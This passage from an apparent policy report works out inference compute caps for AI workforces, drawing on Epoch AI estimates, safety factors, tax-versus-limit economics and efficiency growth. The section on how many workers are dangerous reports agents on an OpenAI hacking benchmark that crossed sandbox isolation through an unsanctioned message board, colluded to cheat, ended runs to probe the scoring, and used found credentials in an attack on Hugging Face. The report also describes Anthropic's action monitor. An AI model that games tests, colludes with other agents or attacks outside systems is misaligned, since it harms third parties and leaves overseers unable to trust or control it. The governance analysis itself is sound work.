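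If the uncertainties are independent and multiply together, removing both narrows the interval from a 750-fold spread to about 570-fold, and the cautious anchor rises from 3.9 × 10¹¹ to about 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The change is small because the widths of independent uncertainties add as squares on a log scale, so the widest one, the number of tokens that equals an hour of human work, accounts for most of the total. For a cap on peak compute, the estimate would still have to include the uncertainty about utilization.

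The choice of percentile matters more. Epoch AI gives only three points (the median and the two ends of its range), but a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the low-compute side of the median, gives estimates for the percentiles in between and beyond. At the 10th percentile the cap for 10,000 workers is about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and at the 1st percentile it is 8 × 10¹⁴, less than the peak speed of one H100. A legislature that wanted 99 percent confidence instead of 95 would have to divide its cap by almost five, and would be relying on the part of the curve where Epoch AI's estimate is least informative.

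### What the existing proposals imply

Current law contains no inference cap to which the rule could apply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order on AI and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI. All three set thresholds by training compute and do not address inference.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, collects the limits from eight proposals. The eight include the 2025 version of Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which would prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and require a licence above 10¹⁷. None of these limits comes with a danger line, but dividing each limit by the compute per worker gives the danger line it implies.

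| Proposal | Limit (FLOP/s) | Danger line, brain anchor | Danger line, median | Danger line, cheap end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, 2024 cap | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 600 | 26,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 6,000 | 260,000 |
| Keep the Future Human, reporting | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 60,000 | 2.6 million |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 600,000 | 26 million |
| Keep the Future Human, cap | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 6 million | 260 million |

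Aguirre meant the 2024 limit to hold a network to roughly the speed of one person, but by the median estimate it would allow the equivalent of about 600 workers. That is still far stricter than any of the later limits. The 2024 cap would allow more than 10,000 workers only if each needed less than 10¹² FLOP/s, and the chance of that is about one in nine on the fitted curve. A regulator who accepted that risk and a danger line of 10,000 workers could therefore adopt the 2024 number unchanged, provided that it applied to a whole system and not to each running copy.

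The 2025 cap would keep the workforce within the same danger line only if each worker needed at least 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the brain figure. Even at the highest compute per worker in Epoch AI's interval, the cap allows 350,000 workers. It is a cautious limit only for someone who thinks the danger starts at hundreds of millions of workers, a workforce the size of a large country's. Aguirre may have had a threshold like that in mind, since he presents the compute limits as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and says such a limit is unlikely to prevent less extreme but still disruptive systems unless it is "quite low".

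The strictest number in Koopmanschap and Barten's collection is 16 H100s, the cluster size at which monitoring would begin under a draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues. By coincidence, 16 H100s would also be enough to run 10,000 workers at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of compute per worker.

### How many workers are dangerous

So far this report has treated the danger line as a fixed number, but nobody knows where it lies, and it depends on the harm in question. Breaking into a company's computers might take a few hundred capable agents, while replacing most of a country's office workers would take millions. Two counts from the summer of 2026 give some idea of the scale.

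One comes from a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, hacking exercises in which an agent proves its success by capturing a hidden "flag". According to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, although they ran in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

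More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the board's first message. Later, one agent found Hugging Face credentials and designed a malicious dataset upload that made the company's server share unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the method.

The other count is from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000". Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August.

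Neither figure is a number of worker equivalents. A worker equivalent is an amount of output, and output varies between agents because one may write ten times as fast as another or sit idle for an hour while software finishes. Mint does not make clear whether the billion decisions and the 30,000 agents belong to the same platform. If they do, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, and it would think at human speed if it wrote about 670 tokens per decision. Anthropic has not said how many tokens an agent writes per decision.

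The two counts also differ in that Anthropic's is the number of agents running at one moment, while Greenblatt's includes every agent that took part over a week, and those may never all have run at once. Some of the ExploitGym agents deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scoring worked, which added to the count without advancing their assigned tasks. And 700 agents in one attack probably repeated much of each other's work.

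Even so, the Hugging Face case makes 10,000 look high for a danger line if the aim is to prevent a cyberattack. Suppose the 700 attackers wrote at human thinking speed, about 8 tokens a second, and their model used as much compute per token as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Writing those tokens would take between 0.6 × 10¹⁵ and 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is under the most cautious cap in the example. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model of unknown size, and processing the agents' input would add to the total, perhaps by a lot. But the estimate suggests that a group this size might fit under almost any cap anyone would consider passing.

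The Anthropic count, by contrast, is a reason to set the danger line higher. If 30,000 agents at one company formed a single system, and each did as much work as one person, a line of 10,000 would forbid something that already happens every day under human supervision. Whether the agents are a single system depends on how much they build on each other's work without a person significantly changing it in between.

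### Combining two uncertainties

A regulator can estimate the danger line as a range and choose a percentile from it, as with the compute per worker. Suppose the best guess is 10,000 workers, with a 90 percent interval from 1,000 to 100,000. Multiplying the low end of that interval by the cautious anchor would give a cap of 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This cap is stricter than a 1 in 20 risk requires, because it assumes that both quantities fall at the cautious ends of their ranges.

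If the two are independent, the correct calculation adds their spreads in the same right-angled way as before. In powers of ten, the cautious anchor is 1.63 below the median compute per worker, and the low danger line is 1 below its best guess:

√(1.63² + 1²) = 1.91

The cap should therefore be 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 82 times (10^1.91) below the central value of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Allowing for a tenfold uncertainty in each direction about the danger line only halves the cap, because the uncertainty about compute per worker is already large.

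Compute per worker and the danger line may not be independent, though. The workers that need the least compute are mostly copies of small models, and it may take more copies of a small model to do serious damage. In that case, low compute per worker comes with a high danger line, and the cap could be somewhat higher than the calculation gives. This reason for a higher cap disappears if developers find ways to run their most capable models with little compute.

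### When experts disagree about the model

Operations researchers have studied similar problems since the late 1950s, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed chance constraints for planning under uncertain demand. A chance constraint allows a plan to break a limit, but only with a small probability that the planner fixes in advance. For an inference cap it reads:

probability that (cap ÷ compute per worker) exceeds the danger line ≤ 5 percent

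The largest cap that satisfies this is the danger line times the 5th percentile of compute per worker, which is the percentile rule again.

A chance constraint assumes a single probability distribution, but with inference caps, experts disagree about the estimation method. A regulator could require the constraint to hold under each expert's distribution separately, which means using the lowest of their 5th percentiles. However, this lets the expert with the most extreme view set the cap. It also makes the cap depend on how many estimates have been published, since the lowest of twenty guesses will usually be lower than the lowest of three.

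Weighting the methods avoids this. Epoch AI produced its own figure this way, mixing the speed-of-thought and timed-task methods because it did not want to rely too much on either. But weighting changes the cautious cap less than one might expect. Suppose a regulator gives the brain estimate a weight of one third and Epoch AI's distribution two thirds, and treats the brain estimate as lying entirely above the range that matters. The 5th percentile of the mixture is then the 7.5th percentile of Epoch AI's distribution, since two thirds of 7.5 is 5. The cap for 10,000 workers rises from 3.9 × 10¹⁵ to about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or to about 9 × 10¹⁵ with equal weights. The brain estimate would need a weight of 90 percent to bring the cap up to Epoch AI's median.

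This works only if the regulator mixes the probabilities instead of averaging the estimates. Averaging 10¹⁵ and 1.7 × 10¹³ gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per worker and a cap of 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would allow some 300,000 workers if the median were right. When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the largest mostly determines their average, and here the largest estimate gives the loosest cap.

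The brain estimate arguably deserves little weight because it assumes software that nobody has written. It is too high for tasks that language models already do with far less compute, but it may be as good a guess as any for tasks they cannot yet do. Its weight should therefore depend on which tasks worry the regulator.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-range planning. The analyst runs a few candidate policies through a large number of possible futures without first trying to agree on probabilities, looks for the conditions under which each policy fails badly, and then prefers one that does tolerably well across most of the futures. The table of three caps and three possible truths is a very small version of this.

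A common way to compare policies in such a table is by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved had the truth been known. For caps, regret is naturally measured in powers of ten, since a cap can be ten times too high or too low. Suppose the true figure could lie anywhere between the low end of the estimates and the brain estimate. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cap with the smallest worst-case regret is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is close to the median cap. If a tenfold excess is ten times as bad as a tenfold shortfall, that cap drops to about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

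The percentile rule contains a similar judgement. If the harm from each kind of mistake grows in proportion to the number of powers of ten, and too high a cap is k times as bad as too low a one, the cap with the lowest expected harm uses this percentile:

best percentile = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

At k = 1, the regulator would use the median estimate. Using the 5th percentile corresponds to k = 19, which in effect treats a cap that is ten times too high as 19 times worse than one that is ten times too low. Someone who thinks the danger from a large AI workforce is catastrophic might find 19 far too small, while someone who doubts there is any danger would see no reason to go below the median. Better estimates of compute per worker would not settle that disagreement.

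### Relying on the tail of a rough estimate

Epoch AI calls its calculation "speculative" and "back-of-the-envelope". The median is uncertain and the ends of the interval are even less certain, so basing a law on one of those ends can seem odd. European engineers design concrete structures around a 5th percentile, the strength that 95 percent of test samples exceed, but they have crushed a great many samples. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI workers.

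But the low end can be compared with an existing model. Kimi K2.6, writing at the pace of human thought for eight hours a day, would need an average of 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than half the cautious anchor. If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5 does on METR's software tasks, it would need 6 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, somewhat above the anchor. These figures exclude the model's input. They suggest that the low end of Epoch AI's interval is roughly what an efficient model needs today, at least on work that takes few tokens.

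A regulator could replace the guess by testing the most efficient available models on tasks with a known human time and taking a low percentile of the measured results. The 1st percentile would still be mostly guesswork, which is a good reason to use the 5th or 10th instead.

### Catching ordinary hardware

A cap of 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cover hardware much smaller than the data centres most proposals target. Aguirre (2024) reassures readers that a top-end gaming card, the RTX 4090, runs at 330 trillion FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of his limit of 10¹⁶. Twelve such cards at peak speed would reach the cautious cap, and a standard server with eight H100s would run at about four times the cap.

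How many owners a low cap affects depends mainly on what the law counts. A cap on the compute each connected system delivers would not affect gamers or film studios, because they aren't running AI models, and a company that serves unrelated customers could own thousands of chips and stay within it. A cap on each cluster's peak compute would restrict nearly every university and start-up that owns a rack of AI chips. The burden of a low cap on these ordinary users is a separate question from whether the cap is safe.

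Enforcement is harder to fix. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a hidden computing site must be to escape inspectors. Satellites can pick out a site of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000 chips the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. The 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single analysis of satellite images, and a determined government could probably conceal a site of that size or larger. Of the three caps in the example, only the one based on the brain, at about 40,000 chips, is high enough for satellites to help much in detecting cheating, but it might allow 26 million workers.

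Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that the authorities already know of, arguing that tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring declared sites would still work at low thresholds, although at greater cost. They estimate that companies have bought 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips openly enough for outsiders to identify the owner, and that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is enough for some 60,000 hidden systems of 16 chips each, the cautious limit.

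A legislature could start monitoring at the cautious figure, as Scher and colleagues do with their 16 H100s, and prohibit only much faster systems. Inspectors would then know about declared systems that might exceed the danger line, but those systems could still run. If the danger line were 10,000 workers and the prohibition were set at the median cap, a system just below the cap would have an even chance of already exceeding the danger line.

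## How large a margin of safety should be and what it costs

A regulator can also start from the central estimate and divide it by a margin of safety:

cap = danger line × median compute per worker ÷ margin

For a danger line of 10,000 workers, Epoch AI's median gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a margin of 10 lowers the cap to 1.7 × 10¹⁶. People who disagree about statistics can still see what such a rule does, since it takes the best guess and allows a tenth of it. (Engineers would call this a safety factor. To them a "safety margin" is an added amount, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft.)

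Once the regulator has a probability distribution for compute per worker, each margin corresponds to a percentile. Suppose the distribution is log-normal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If its standard deviation is s powers of ten, then

margin = 10^(z × s)

where z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence that a system at the cap stays below the danger line, and 2.326 for 99 percent. Epoch AI's interval of 400,000 to 300 million workers spans 2.9 powers of ten. A 90 percent interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so s is about 0.87.

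margin at 95 percent = 10^(1.645 × 0.87) ≈ 27

margin at 99 percent = 10^(2.326 × 0.87) ≈ 106

The cautious anchor, read directly from the interval, is 43 times below the median. The symmetrical curve gives 27 because it averages the interval's two unequal sides. The top of the interval is 43 times the median, while the bottom is only about 18 times below it. A regulator would be wise to use 43, since each worker needs little compute on the longer side, but the symmetrical curve makes the rest of the arithmetic much simpler.

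The formula also gives the risk that remains with a given margin. A margin of 2 would leave a 36 percent chance that a system at the cap exceeds the danger line. A margin of 10 would leave about 12 percent, and a margin of 100 about 1 percent.

### Errors outside the estimate

These percentages cover only the uncertainty that the estimators thought of. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) lists five things that safety factors guard against in structural engineering: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Engineers can often put probabilities on loads and materials. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the chance that it is wrong.

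The units mistake that made the published GPT-4 figure wrong by a factor of a thousand was a human error of this kind. A regulator who relied on that figure would have allowed a thousand times too much compute, and even with a safety margin of 106, the cap would have been about nine times too high.

Suppose a regulator accepts a total risk of 5 percent and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the calculation is so wrong that no realistic margin would help. That leaves about 3 percent for the uncertainty inside the estimate, so the margin has to rise from 27 to about 42. No realistic margin could bring the total risk down to 1 percent.

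The shape of the curve is also a guess. Hansson notes that engineers often have too few measurements to tell one type of distribution from another, and that the choice hardly affects the middle of the range but can change the extremes enormously. Epoch AI's interval has the same problem. A curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) can have the same median and the same 95 percent margin of 27, yet its 99 percent margin is about 580 instead of 106. The data don't favour either curve, so a regulator's claim of 99 percent confidence depends mostly on which curve the regulator chose.

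### How engineers and toxicologists choose their factors

In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a safety factor of 2 for parts under tension. A factor this small can work because engineers test their materials to destruction and know from experience how bridges and boilers fail.

Modern building codes have largely replaced a single safety factor with several smaller ones, one for each kind of load and material, set so that the finished structure meets a target probability of failure. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structures, aim for roughly 1 in 14,000 over 50 years for an ordinary building. Meeting that target with Epoch AI's interval would require a margin of about 2,000, which would lower the cap for 10,000 workers to about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a quarter of the rated speed of one high-end gaming card.

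Engineers disagree about how far to take this approach. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but in most applications the uncertainties are too large for them to calculate an objective probability of failure.

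Toxicologists work with much larger factors. They find the highest dose at which laboratory animals show no observable harm and divide it by 100 to get a dose they consider safe for people. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the number in the 1950s, and *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes their choice as arbitrary. Toxicologists later explained the 100 as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans, times 10 for differences among humans.

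In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each of these tens into two parts, one for how the body processes a chemical and one for how strongly it reacts. He chose values that still multiplied to 100, partly to avoid re-evaluating every known toxicant. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the European Food Safety Authority's practice, keeps the 100 because changing a number in worldwide use would need international agreement. It recommends that an international expert group review the basis for the number. A legislature that picks a round margin for an inference cap should expect the number to stay in use long after people have forgotten the reasons for it.

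Toxicologists use smaller safety factors when they have better data. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan*, a review of 46 official limits on chemicals in food, reports factors of 1 to 10 for limits based on human data and 100 to 3,000 for those based on animal data. Likewise, if better tests halved the spread in compute per worker from 0.87 to 0.435 powers of ten, the 95 percent margin for a compute cap would fall from 27 to about 5. The regulator could then raise the cap fivefold at the same risk, which is a strong reason to pay for the tests.

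Testing can narrow the range of estimates for compute per AI worker, but it can't determine in the same way how many workers would be dangerous. An engineer can load a beam until it breaks, and a toxicologist can raise a dose until the animals fall ill, but nobody can responsibly keep adding AI workers to a system until it does irreversible damage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* contrasts this with aviation, where regulators can calculate risk from historical data and known kinds of failure. AI developers have had some alarming incidents, but no series of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

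### Four cautious estimates and one extreme cap

Compute per worker is a product of several uncertain quantities, and a regulator might take a cautious value for each. Suppose there are four, such as the model's size, the tokens it writes per hour of human work, the input it has to process afresh, and the number of failed attempts. If they are independent and equally uncertain, a total spread of 0.87 powers of ten means each has a spread of 0.87 ÷ √4 = 0.435 powers of ten.

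margin for one input at 95 percent = 10^(1.645 × 0.435) ≈ 5.2

margin for all four = 5.2⁴ ≈ 730

The stacked margin leaves a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the danger line, because all four inputs would have to be badly wrong in the same direction at once. For 10,000 workers, it gives a cap of 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, again below the rated speed of a gaming card. A margin of 27 would have given 95 percent confidence overall. To get that, the regulator should set each input at about its 80th percentile, a factor of 2.3 per input.

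*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) analyses this effect, which it also calls "creeping safety", for products of log-normal quantities. With n independent inputs of equal spread, the stacked margin is the correct margin raised to the power √n, so four inputs square it and nine cube it. The effect is weaker if one input dominates the uncertainty, as the number of tokens per hour of human work probably does. With one spread of 0.8 and three of 0.2, the total spread is still 0.87, but the stacked margin falls to about 200.

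Stacking gives the right answer only if the errors in the inputs are perfectly correlated. Their spreads then add directly, and the 95 percent margin is 730.

*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the US environment agency made this mistake in its programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, choosing an acceptable level of risk and then issuing calculation rules that led to far stricter clean-ups. But multiplying safety factors does not always produce an extreme result. Martin and colleagues point out that toxicologists meant each factor of ten as an adequate value, not a worst case, so the product may not be especially cautious.

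With inference caps, safety margins could stack up without anyone intending it. A laboratory might report a low figure for compute per token, an agency might take a high estimate of efficiency, a ministry might choose a low danger line, and a legislature might round the result down. The simplest protection is for everyone to report their best estimate with its uncertainty, and for one body to apply the margin once, at the end.

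### Weighing the two mistakes

A cap that is too high may allow irreversible harm, while a cap that is too low costs something every day that it stands. Let H be the loss if a system crosses the danger line, and let C be the benefits that society forgoes, over the life of the cap, for each tenfold reduction. If m is the margin in powers of ten, so that m = 1 means tenfold, then

expected loss = H × P(m) + C × m

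where P(m) is the chance that a system at the cap exceeds the danger line. Tightening the cap lowers P(m) but raises the cost, and the best margin is where one more small step costs as much as it saves. For a log-normal distribution, that gives

m = s × √(2 ln(H ÷ (2.5 × s × C)))

where 2.5 is the square root of 2π. The table applies this to Epoch AI's spread and a danger line of 10,000 workers.

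| H ÷ C | Best margin | Chance of exceeding the line | Cap (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 21 percent | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 33 | 4 percent | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 250 | 0.3 percent | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.02 percent | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

If the ratio is below about 2.2, the formula has no solution and loosening the cap always reduces the expected loss, so someone who believes the ratio is that low has no reason to want a cap.

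This result assumes that the harm is a fixed loss that occurs once a system crosses the line. If the harm grows by the same amount with each power of ten beyond the line, the earlier rule for choosing a percentile applies. Under that rule, a margin of 27 is appropriate if a cap ten times too high is 19 times as bad as one ten times too low, and a margin of 106 is appropriate if it is 99 times as bad.

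It also assumes that each tenfold reduction in the cap loses the same amount of benefit. That seems reasonable if each step affects a new group of lawful users, starting with large data centres and then reaching company servers and home computers. But if benefits are proportional to the number of workers, the first tenfold cut removes 90 percent of them, and further cuts remove little more. If the total benefit is one tenth of H, the best margin is then several thousand, which is close to a ban.

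The best margin can also depend on how long the cap lasts. If the danger is a single event, such as the first time anyone runs a system that large, C grows with each year the cap stands but H does not. Extending a cap from one year to ten then cuts H/C to a tenth, and the best margin might fall from 250 to 33. A short emergency cap can therefore be much stricter than a permanent one. If the danger recurs every day, C and H grow together and the cap's length makes no difference.

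### A hard limit or a price

A government could also tax compute instead of capping it. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each approach is better. If the regulator knew everything, a tax and a limit could produce the same result. But the regulator doesn't know what it costs firms to comply. A tax fixes what firms pay for another unit and leaves the quantity uncertain, whereas a limit fixes the quantity and leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman's result can be written as

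advantage of a tax = σ² × (C″ − |B″|) ÷ (2 × C″²)

where σ² is the uncertainty about marginal cost, C″ is how steeply that cost rises, and |B″| is how steeply the marginal benefit of restraint falls. A limit is better when the benefit curve is steeper. For an inference cap, that means the danger must rise sharply around some number of workers. If every additional worker adds about the same small amount of risk, a tax is better.

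Wrongly choosing a tax can be a much more serious error than wrongly choosing a limit. With σ² and C″ both equal to 1 and |B″| equal to 4, the formula gives −1.5, which favors a limit. Swapping the two slopes gives only +0.09, which favors a tax. Weitzman noted that a tax can be a disastrous choice far more often than a limit, and that planners who know little about the slopes may prefer the "more conservative quantity mode". His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be more efficient than ordering them, but too few planes might turn up.

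Epoch AI's cost figures suggest that the effect of a tax would be hard to predict. An engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for an hour-long debugging job that GPT-5 might do for $1 to $10. To make the AI as expensive as the engineer, a tax would have to multiply its cost by 5 to 100. A tax that stops one use could barely affect another, and a wealthy company or a government could pay it and carry on.

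Uncertainty about the danger line does not by itself favour a limit over a tax, because it affects both equally and drops out of Weitzman's formula for comparing them. But Weitzman adds a correction that favours a limit when costs and benefits move together, and it probably applies here. If AI workers turn out to need little compute, each FLOP is both more valuable to the operator and more dangerous. Under a tax, operators would then buy the most compute when the regulator wants them to buy the least.

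Other parts of the theory favour taxes. The case for a tax is stronger when there are many independent firms, because those that value compute most can buy it while the others cut back. This matters less if a few developers with similar technology run all the largest systems. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, reports that economists strongly favour taxes for climate change, because damage comes from the carbon already in the air and a few years of emissions add little to it. Inference differs because the danger depends on how much computation a system is doing now. Weitzman also notes that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity does better than either instrument alone. For compute, that could mean a tax on large systems and a hard cap at a higher level.

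A tax also needs a unit. *Position (2026)*, a proposal to tax AI by the token, argues against taxing FLOP because the tax on the same work would halve if the operator found a way to do it with half the computation. This is a serious objection if the tax is meant to replace lost wages or tax revenue, but it matters less for safety, because a hard limit on FLOP would also allow more work as efficiency improved.

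Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by scaling it up, which it cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much it cares about harm to others. They prove that a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period gives the best worst-case guarantee among a wide class of policies that includes taxes. The firm should be free to scale as slowly as it likes below the cap, because a firm that holds back is usually waiting for information that would also help society. Their cap changes as the regulator learns, so the result does not support a fixed number like 10²⁰.

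### What a low cap costs

If Epoch AI's median is right, a cap with a margin of 27 allows 370 workers where the legislature would have accepted 10,000. By the least favourable of the debugging figures, each missing worker would have saved 40 dollars an hour, so the loss is about 3 million dollars per eight-hour day for every system that would otherwise have run at the danger line. The loss applies only to work that needs one large connected system. A company could still translate documents for millions of people, but it might not be able to run a large search for new drugs.

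Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) provides a rare estimate of what caution costs an AI company's customers. It models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, while a regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of service under the least costly policy of the type he studies, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Under a policy that would still work if the research were 31 percent less productive, they lose 13 percent, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If the research then turns out as expected, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. The example shows that a margin against a modest error can triple the cost, but the model's rules differ from an inference cap, and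 its 75 percent risk without regulation is a forecasting group's judgement.

A low cap also gives operators more reason to cheat. If law-abiding companies run 370 workers, a competitor secretly running at the median cap has 27 times as many and needs only about 700 chips. Law-abiding operators would also have reason to split their systems and put a token human between the parts. Inspectors would have to examine smaller and smaller sites. Keep the Future Human concedes that a compute limit is bound to raise objections over privacy and surveillance, even though it would involve only a handful of large companies at first.

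These objections could bring the law down. Suppose a cap with a margin of 27 has a 20 percent chance of repeal, a cap with a margin of 10 has a 5 percent chance, and developers cross the danger line after any repeal. The total risk is then

margin of 27: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24 percent

margin of 10: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12 ≈ 16 percent

The looser cap is safer, although nobody can estimate the chance of repeal with much confidence. Repeal might also be worse than never having had a cap. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ends.

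### The argument from precaution

Supporters of a strict cap argue that the usual weighing of costs and benefits is the wrong method when one outcome is irreversible. In a footnote on where developers should stop, Aguirre's Keep the Future Human recommends a precautionary principle. Once companies have deployed a powerful system, rolling it back is extremely difficult, and even an undeployed system creates pressure to use it and may be leaked or stolen. Aguirre therefore considers it dangerous to build systems first and then decide whether they are too dangerous.

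European law already contains a version of this principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* cites a ruling by the EU's General Court that authorities should put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests when risks are uncertain. The paper also applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence that it threatens human survival.

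Hansson illustrates the case with a ship that experts have calculated to be practically unsinkable. By their figures, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result could be a disaster.

But caution has risks of its own. Sunstein himself criticizes strong forms of the precautionary principle, which can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A low cap might delay a medicine or push research into hidden sites. In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, rules that reserve most compute for customers and safety work raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because they slow the laboratory down and it spends longer with each dangerous model. Cost also still matters, because Sunstein wants governments to choose the cheapest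 way of reducing a risk.

Critics also doubt that compute tracks danger closely enough to justify a hard prohibition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, although its subject is training compute. A wide margin makes it less likely that a dangerous system stays under the cap, but it also forbids many harmless systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* takes a middle position, arguing that restrictions on how companies may use models need careful cost-benefit analysis, but that compute may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate the risks themselves. Requiring developers to register large systems burdens them so little that it needs much less justification.

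The precautionary argument best supports having a cap and keeping some margin even if the best estimate looks safe. It gives little help in choosing the margin's size. Some precautions, such as lifeboats on a ship, have only small drawbacks, but a 730-fold margin would limit a system to less computing power than a gaming card. Supporters of a margin that large need to claim either that H is hundreds of times C or that the estimates of compute per worker are much worse than Epoch AI thinks.

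## Keeping the cap safe as AI becomes more efficient

A cap's margin of safety starts shrinking as soon as the cap takes effect, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute. Smaller models, which need fewer FLOP per token, catch up with older, larger ones. Developers also reduce the arithmetic needed to run a model of a given size, for instance by caching more of its input. A better model may also finish a job in fewer tokens because it makes fewer false starts.

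Efficiency growth, g, is the factor by which all of this together reduces compute per worker in a year. After t years:

compute per worker = starting compute per worker ÷ g^t

workers under a fixed cap = starting number of workers × g^t

A cap with a margin M starts out allowing M times fewer workers than the danger line, on the central estimate. The margin is gone when g^t equals M, so

years the margin lasts = ln M ÷ ln g

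To keep the number of workers constant, the cap has to fall by a factor of g every year:

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ g^t

With the 43-fold margin from Epoch AI's interval, the cap is 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which allows 230 workers if the median is right. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the same cap allows 690 workers after one year, 2,100 after two and 6,200 after three. At 16× a year, it allows 3,700 after one year and 59,000 after two.

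| Efficiency growth per year | 43-fold margin lasts | Chance of exceeding the line after one year | Falling cap reaches one gaming card after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.4 years | 12 percent | 2.2 years |
| 6× | 2.1 years | 19 percent | 1.4 years |
| 16× | 1.4 years | 33 percent | 0.9 years |
| 60× | 0.9 years | over half | 0.6 years |

The second column overstates how long the cap stays safe, because by the time the margin runs out, a system at the cap has an even chance of exceeding the danger line, whereas the regulator had aimed for a 1 in 20 chance. The third column shows how quickly confidence in the cap falls, using the curve fitted earlier to the low-compute side of Epoch AI's interval. The last column gives the time until the cap equals the peak speed of a single RTX 4090, assuming the legislature lowers the cap by g every year.

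A wider margin adds little time. Making it ten times wider keeps the cap safe for another 2.1 years if AI efficiency improves 3× a year, but for only ten more months at 16× and less than seven at 60×.

### Which growth rate the formula needs

Published rates of efficiency improvement run from less than 2× a year to several hundred, largely because they measure different things. Some measure the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, and others measure the price of running one. The formula instead uses the inference compute that the most efficient available model needs to do a fixed amount of work, a figure nobody publishes directly.

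The rates in the table above come from studies of training. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given level fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale. The yearly factor reported from it is about 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

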